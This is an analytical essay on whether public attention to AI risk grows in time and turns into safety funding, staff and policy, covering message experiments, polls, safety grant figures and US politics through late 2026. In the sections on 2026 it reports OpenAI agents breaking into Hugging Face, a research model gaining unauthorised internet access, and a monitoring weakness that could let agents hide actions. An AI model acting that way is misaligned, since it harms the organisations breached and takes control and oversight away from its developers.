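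Menon and Zhang's result gives some support to the premise that attention won't rise in time by itself. If people discount forecasts until they see the effects, published timelines will do little to speed up their response. A campaigner who names 2027 may therefore raise little extra concern, while risking her credibility if the date is wrong.

All of this comes from a study of jobs. A worker who hears that AI will threaten her job in two years can plan to retrain, but she can't do anything similar about humanity losing control of AI, so hearing a near date for that could affect her differently. The study is also more than two years old. When Menon and Zhang ran it, few Americans had used an AI agent or read about one breaking into a company. The study could be repeated with 2028 in place of 2026 and with added questions about safety tests and slower development.

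### Choosing which danger to describe

The danger a message describes may matter more than the date it gives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 short messages about AI in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say openly that they want to mobilise the public in favour of regulation.

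The survey tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message scores well if people choose it as the most compelling more often than as the least, and zero if they choose it equally often as each.

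Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last, and were the worst or second-worst for most groups, though they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

"Best" here means that people preferred a message to the others on the list. The scores don't measure how many people any message would persuade. The ranking would be the same whether a message about jobs and one about extinction led 40% and 30% of readers to sign a petition, or 4% and 3%. Respondents also had to predict what would motivate them, which people aren't very good at, and all of them saw messages, so there was no control group.

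Three messages per theme is also a small number. Mental health had a low average mainly because of one message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero. Better-written messages might have raised extinction's average too, although its low rank in nearly every group suggests that the subject was at least part of the problem.

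Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for its poor results. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed opinion. They attribute its success to the fact that millions of viewers could still remember the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but it implies that people can face an existential threat if they have something concrete to picture. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 may have given them a modest example.

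Messages about jobs, the winning theme, could lead to more retraining instead of regulation. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The team hopes that anger about harm to children or workers will lead to independent audits and tests before release, which would also help against catastrophic risks. But they concede that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

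### An evening at Harvard

The argument that AI could destroy humanity takes longer to explain than the sentence or two in a survey message. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented it in a 13-minute talk to about 180 people at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

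*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys of attendees before and after the event. The main question was AI Impacts' direct question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges. They also said how confident they were in that answer and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the second survey, they also reported how much they had previously heard about the subject.

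Kestin and Soares could match 89 people's answers from before and after. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range as before, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Support for making the risk a global priority was already at 93% and rose to 96%, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

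The effect depended on what people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) It makes sense that an argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people, so it means very little.

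Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have reported higher numbers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who clearly wanted them to, and anonymity only partly removes that pressure. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if people tend to move up as they would be if moves up and down were equally likely. This makes chance a poor explanation, but the ratio would be the same if politeness caused the whole shift.

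Another concern is that 40 attendees left early and answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who began would be 4.4 points, not 6.4.

The audience was also very unusual. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed with the statement about global priority. Kestin and Soares note that only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with it in a 2024 survey, and 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. Even the attendees who knew little about the arguments arrived with risk estimates about as high as everyone else's, so the talk's effect on them is a poor guide to how it would affect a random group of voters. The paper was also written by the event's speaker and moderator.

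A fairer test wouldn't be hard to arrange. The organisers could invite twice as many people as the hall holds, admit half of them by lottery, and send both halves the same questions a month later. That would provide the missing control group and remove most of the social pressure, though both groups would still consist of people who wanted to come.

### The charge that extinction distracts from present harms

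Some critics think such events do harm even if they persuade people. They argue that attention is limited, and that dramatic stories about the end of humanity take headlines and ministers' time away from people wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm or targeted with fake pornography. They add that this suits AI companies, because a debate about hypothetical future systems draws scrutiny away from the products these companies already sell.

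A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial but disputes this view. The criticism is older than ChatGPT-era headlines. An arts and humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence very easy to talk about, which doesn't mean that it poses the greatest risk. The UK House of Lords didn't rule out catastrophe, but it considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports this warning, adds that the framing comes from wealthy countries and neglects harms elsewhere, such as the misinformation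 campaigns that Kenya experienced before large language models.

The psychological part of this argument can be tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

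The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes relative to the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
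| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only negative number of the six just missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they had run, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. The P value for June implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any distraction is probably small. Only the rise of 0.18 in February clearly survived the correction, so reading about extinction may, if anything, make people think AI is more capable of ordinary harm too. This fits Rethink Priorities' earlier finding that people who worry more about one kind of risk tend to worry more about the other.

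Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, as expected, but oddly rated the impact of both about equally. Taken literally, this means a catastrophe for humanity would matter about as much as biased software. Perhaps most answers were already near the top of the scale, which left no room to separate the two. Either way, the impact question is poorly suited to detecting small changes in priorities.

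The critics also have a good reply: participants didn't have to choose between risks. They could give high ratings to both extinction and biased hiring software, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a regulator has a fixed number of inspectors, who can't examine hiring software while they are testing whether a model can help somebody build a weapon. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments, which leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

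I don't think the survey result or a list of regulators' speeches can settle that argument. Settling it would take records of how newspapers, funders and agencies divided their effort before and after the 2023 warnings. Even then, a growing budget for catastrophic risks would count as distraction only if work on present harms got less funding than it otherwise would have.

### From an answer to a signature

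Politicians can do more than headline writers to turn worry into policy, though they may gain little by trying. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.

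In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. So a few paragraphs can change what people say they want from government, although Menon and Zhang's dates did not, possibly because these statements proposed a policy as well as describing a threat. Battiston and colleagues also had a much larger sample, so they could detect smaller effects.

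They then offered people a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one. The share was about 3 percentage points lower among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement, even though the balanced statement had increased demand for intervention. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign but only about 3% did, even though they had been given the link.

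The statements also brought people's opinions closer together, because each had more effect on those who had started with the opposite view. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties avoid the subject, since an issue that doesn't divide voters is of little use for winning them over. But the invented politician had no party, and the same statement from a well-known Democrat or Republican might well push people apart. PsyPost's *new research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes evidence that Americans' views of AI policy are already lining up with their party loyalties.

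### One message, one sitting

Nearly all of these studies measure what happens within an hour of a single message, which isn't how people normally encounter AI news. By 2024, the control groups had also already heard a lot about AI, including the release of ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023. An experiment in 2024 therefore measures the effect of one more message, which could be close to zero even if the earlier messages had mattered a lot.

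The practical value of a message depends heavily on how long its effect lasts. Suppose a message raises support for regulation by 6.7 points, as the pessimistic statement did for intervention, and half of the effect disappears every two weeks. After six weeks, less than 1 point is left. But if people hear a similar message every week and the effects add up, support settles about 23 points above where it started. A survey taken on the day of the first message would give the same result in both cases. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their study can't follow changes in individuals over time, and the Harvard survey didn't follow up with its audience after the event.

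Respondents can also guess what a researcher is interested in. Someone who is asked about extinction right after reading five headlines about it may give a higher answer because of that guess, even if their concern hasn't changed. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the control group has no headlines to guess from.

Measuring actions would avoid some of these difficulties, but few people act, so experiments need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in real signatures from 3% to 4%, a researcher needs about 5,300 people in each of two groups. Together, that is nearly as many people as Battiston and colleagues surveyed across three countries. To find out whether people are still acting three months later, she would need to start with more than 21,000 if half of them didn't answer her second email.

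## Whether public attention brings more safety work

Public attention to AI risk makes AI safer only if it leads someone to act, such as by funding research or passing a law. The premise that attention won't rise in time by itself is therefore partly a claim about what happens after it rises. Attention rose in 2023 and again in the summer and autumn of 2026, and enough time has passed to check what governments, companies and donors did next.

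### People, papers and money

In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked at organisations focused on AI safety, counting part-time staff as fractions. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found 400 in total, which implies growth of 40% a year, though some of the increase probably comes from a more thorough search.

The total could be too high or too low. It leaves out many Chinese groups and many academics who study safety in ordinary computer science departments. But it also lists one organisation twice and includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where, by one staff member's guess, only about a quarter of the work is relevant.

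Counts inside the AI companies disagree far more. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that everyone working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figures as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, compared with only 25 in the September 2025 count. Hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference in six months. The earlier count may have included only people researching how to control future systems, while Olson's may have included everyone who works to stop today's chatbots from giving dangerous advice.

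Published research has grown faster than staff. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Its definition of safety covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable systems". Few such systems existed in 2020, so part of the rise probably comes from researchers applying familiar methods to bigger models.

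Funding for safety work has grown fastest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 grantmakers, whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These sums count some money twice, because grantmakers also give through one another, and part of the 2026 total is still only planned. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total but hadn't published a list of its AI grants by November.

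For comparison, Tom's Hardware put the 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up 77% in a year.

| What is counted | Earlier | Later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at safety organisations | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 40% |
| Safety papers at ten conferences | 34 (2020) | 1,282 (2025) | 107% |
| All papers at those conferences | 6,946 (2020) | 20,160 (2025) | 24% |
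| Grants from 13 safety funders | $570 million (2025) | $1.85 billion (2026, expected) | 225% |
| Capital spending by four technology companies | $410 billion (2025) | $725 billion (2026, planned) | 77% |

Safety grants equal about 0.26% of the four companies' capital spending, up from 0.14% the year before, so the grants grew faster than the spending. The percentages are hard to interpret, because the companies' total includes data centres that serve ordinary customers, while the grants exclude companies' and governments' own safety spending. The number of safety staff probably hasn't kept pace with the industry, since OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 roughly four years later.

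Assuming safety organisations added another 40% to their staff in 2026, funders have about $1.2 million for each person, more than twice as much as in 2025. Some of this pays for computing power and higher salaries. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which supplies more than half of the 2026 money, says its main constraint is staff time.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. It attributes the urgency to experts' shorter timelines and the need to prepare the field for a wave of new donors. It does not list public concern as a reason for the growth. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The largest increase in safety funding so far therefore seems to come from a small group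 of people who already took AI risk seriously and became more worried as the models improved.

### What followed the warnings of 2023

Governments responded to the first rise in attention within months. In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and both Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which dangers would lead them to withhold a model. The European Union opened its AI Office that year. By September 2025 the British, American and European bodies employed about 135 of the 1,100 people in the staff count.

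It is hard to say how much of this the public caused. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic two weeks before he announced the Bletchley summit, so he had heard the warnings from insiders. ChatGPT would also have given ministers a reason to act even if voters had ignored it. The staff counts weakly suggest that attention brought in policy staff more than researchers. Technical safety research began to grow quickly around 2020, well before ChatGPT, while policy and advocacy work sped up around 2023.

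Several of these gains didn't last. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the following month, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* quotes the head of Coefficient Giving as saying that both institutes have struggled to keep staff. But both still exist, and the British one has assembled a fund of over £27 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

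Company promises have held up less well than the institutes. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible for this work. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

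Anthropic gave up little by promising to pause in 2023, when its models were far from the danger levels it had set. By 2026, it might have lost its place among the leading companies by pausing. Public concern was rising again by early 2026, as the polls on jobs show, but Anthropic still dropped the pledge. Commercial pressure seems to have mattered more, probably because few voters had heard of the promise and none could enforce it.

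### What followed the breach of July 2026

AI companies acted faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. Anthropic said later that month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after another of its research models gained limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, after a security overhaul that barred internet access.

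The incidents explain these pauses better than public attention does. A company whose agents have just escaped needs to find out how, whether or not the public is paying attention, and customers are unlikely to trust an agent that breaks into other firms. The September pause also ended once OpenAI had made its repairs, even though an election in which AI was a major issue was only a month away.

Attention may have had more effect on how much OpenAI told outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Also in October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents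 keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

Redwood could also help investigate the July breach because it already had experienced staff. Coefficient Giving had awarded it $36 million in November 2025, eight months before the breach. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers. Sudden public alarm can create demand for such researchers, but training them takes years. This is some of the best evidence that early safety work is useful even if public attention rises later.

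The White House accord of 29 September has too many possible causes to separate. Six technology companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but have no legal duty to keep these promises. The accord came 17 days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace and five weeks before the midterm elections. Companies that expected Congress to impose rules also had a reason to write their own first.

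Warnings from insiders seem to have mattered most in Congress. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), a mid-September report, describes new urgency after "grim warnings from industry leaders". Party leaders had shown little interest in earlier bipartisan proposals. Voters' opinions had changed less than the identity of the people giving the warnings. The share of voters who thought AI could threaten humanity was about the same in October as a year earlier.

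State laws impose firmer duties than the accord, but the most important ones can't be a response to the events of July. California's governor signed a law on advanced AI models in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter one, and New York's law was already an issue in a congressional primary in June 2026. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that these laws and those of Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the baseline for companies. Public attention in 2023 may have contributed to the state laws, though state politicians also had more immediate concerns, such as chatbots' effects on children.

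### Congress after the midterms

The election gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the next four weeks, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly after incidents. It also reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

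The leading safety bill is the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require developers to report incidents and accept independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June, a month before the breach. His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now reworking it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and may go ahead without him.

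By the beginning of December, Congress had passed none of the main safety bills. Legislation on data centres moved faster. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits and protect households from the cost of the centres' electricity. Support for tighter controls on chip exports to China also grew, but mostly because of a national-security scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia.

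Despite their new majorities, Democrats can't pass most bills alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republicans in the House. Democrats can hold hearings without his signature, and House committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

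### How far public opinion moves policy

Political scientists have studied this question for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) examined hundreds of shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected if there were no connection. The match was closer on highly salient issues. This is discouraging for AI, which ranked eleventh among election issues.

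*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is more pessimistic. Among the 1,779 proposed policy changes it covers, those with about 80% public support were adopted only about 43% of the time. Gilens and Page found that the average citizen's opinion had almost no separate effect after they accounted for the views of wealthy people and organised interests. Critics reply that rich and average Americans usually want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion influenced policy.

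Support for AI safety rules is about as high as in that example. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain such rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result. If AI followed the historical pattern, a federal law would still have slightly less than an even chance of passing.

Politicians can also protect safety rules while public attention is low. In July 2025, after some measures of concern had fallen from their 2023 levels, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*, reports that many opponents worried about overriding states on child safety and copyright. House Republicans tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill that winter but gave up, according to Fox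 News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*. President Trump soon ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws anyway.

Researchers can't tell from two rises in attention what caused the responses to them. In both 2023 and 2026, new AI abilities, insiders' warnings and public alarm came within months of each other, and there is no year in which public alarm rose alone to compare them with. Researchers could learn more by comparing the 50 states. If legislatures passed more safety laws where concern had risen fastest, after controlling for which party was in power, that would be better evidence of an effect than anything available so far.

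### When attention fails or backfires

Public attention can focus on the wrong problem. Voters passed more than 40 local measures against data centres in November, but none of them will stop a model from deceiving its developers, and a company blocked in one county can usually build in the next. Still, people who get involved over another issue sometimes take up AI safety too. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, centred his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Senator Mark Warner's plan for AI combines a fund for retraining workers with federal testing of models. A package like that may give politicians a popular reason to vote for unfamiliar safety tests.

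Silva's data slightly support the older criticism that safety work distracts from the harm AI already does. Safety papers have overtaken ethics papers but discuss direct harm to society much less often: 11% of them do, while the figure for ethics papers is 78%. The two fields clearly study different things, but conference papers can't show that one displaced the other.

A second danger is that AI safety becomes a Democratic cause. In late 2025, almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. A year later, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) described Democrats winning by campaigning against the AI industry, some of whose biggest donors gave mostly to Republicans. If Republican voters come to see safety rules as an attack on their side, the rules will not get the 60 votes they need in the Senate.

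The industry still has opponents in both parties. Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders spoke in favour of restricting AI at the same event in September. A Texas Republican helps lead the new House caucus. I expect partisanship to hurt broad bills such as the FRONTIER Act more than narrow ones, because a Republican can support incident reports without endorsing everything Democrats say about technology companies. Narrow bills may not be enough for anyone who thinks only strict limits on advanced AI would help.

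The industry's money is a more direct obstacle. Leading the Future, a group that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The rival group Public First, which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the donations to its political arm came from Anthropic, so safety advocates depended on an AI company for much of their money.

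It is hard to tell from either side's results how much that money influenced the elections. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many were running in safe seats. Public First backed 17, and 10 were elected. In the most prominent contest between the two groups, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in which Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

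That victory had drawbacks for Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. The Straits Times' *US midterms* suggests that heavy spending by technology donors may have energised their opponents in some races. But the industry can stop a bill without winning elections if it persuades enough senators or the president to block it, whereas advocates have to win at every stage.

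Public attention would backfire most seriously if it sped up AI development. If voters and politicians hear that AGI is close and will decide who leads the world, they may conclude that their country has to build it first. In September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. People who publicise short timelines could strengthen that argument, because a rival's one-year lead matters more if the race ends in three years.

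But politicians were making this argument before the warnings of 2026. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes how the administration justified its order against state laws by the need to compete with China. AI companies make the same argument, and would continue to if safety advocates said nothing. The danger of saying that AGI is close probably depends on what else people hear. A warning that AGI is close and that nobody yet knows how to control it gives both countries a reason to be careful, but it may do harm if listeners remember only that AGI is close. None of the experiments on messages about AI seems to have tested which part people remember.

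### How crowded the field will be if AGI comes early

At the recent growth rate of 40% a year, safety organisations would do about 11,000 person-years of work between 2026 and the end of 2029, on top of the few thousand already done. That is similar to the 10,000 assumed for an early arrival in the worked example. In that example, extra work on the early scenario is worth four times as much as work on the late one. At 21% a year, the long-run growth rate for technical staff, the total would be about 7,000.

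Attention would have to produce much faster growth to remove that advantage. If staff doubled every year, the field would have 17,600 people in 2029 and would do about 33,000 person-years of work by the end of that year. Together with earlier work, this comes close to the 40,000 person-years at which the two scenarios are equally good targets. The attention of 2023 brought far slower growth, although it came with new institutes and three years of rising budgets. These figures leave out most company staff and academics. If the field is actually three times as large, even growth of 40% would give the early scenario roughly 40,000 person-years.

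AI safety may be shorter of people than of money. TNW cites an estimate that wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic could add about $37 billion a year to American giving if both companies go public. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive another $1.85 billion a year, as much as its main funders expect to give in 2026. TNW raises the concern that a fall in AI companies' value would cut the budget for checking their work. That is a bigger risk if AGI comes late, because companies close to building it would probably be worth more.

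A donor who expects AGI by 2029 can therefore assume that many others will give too. An experienced researcher has less competition, at least until AI agents can do so much of the research that money can replace staff. If she joins the field in 2027 and recent growth continues, she will be one of about 2,000 people in it.
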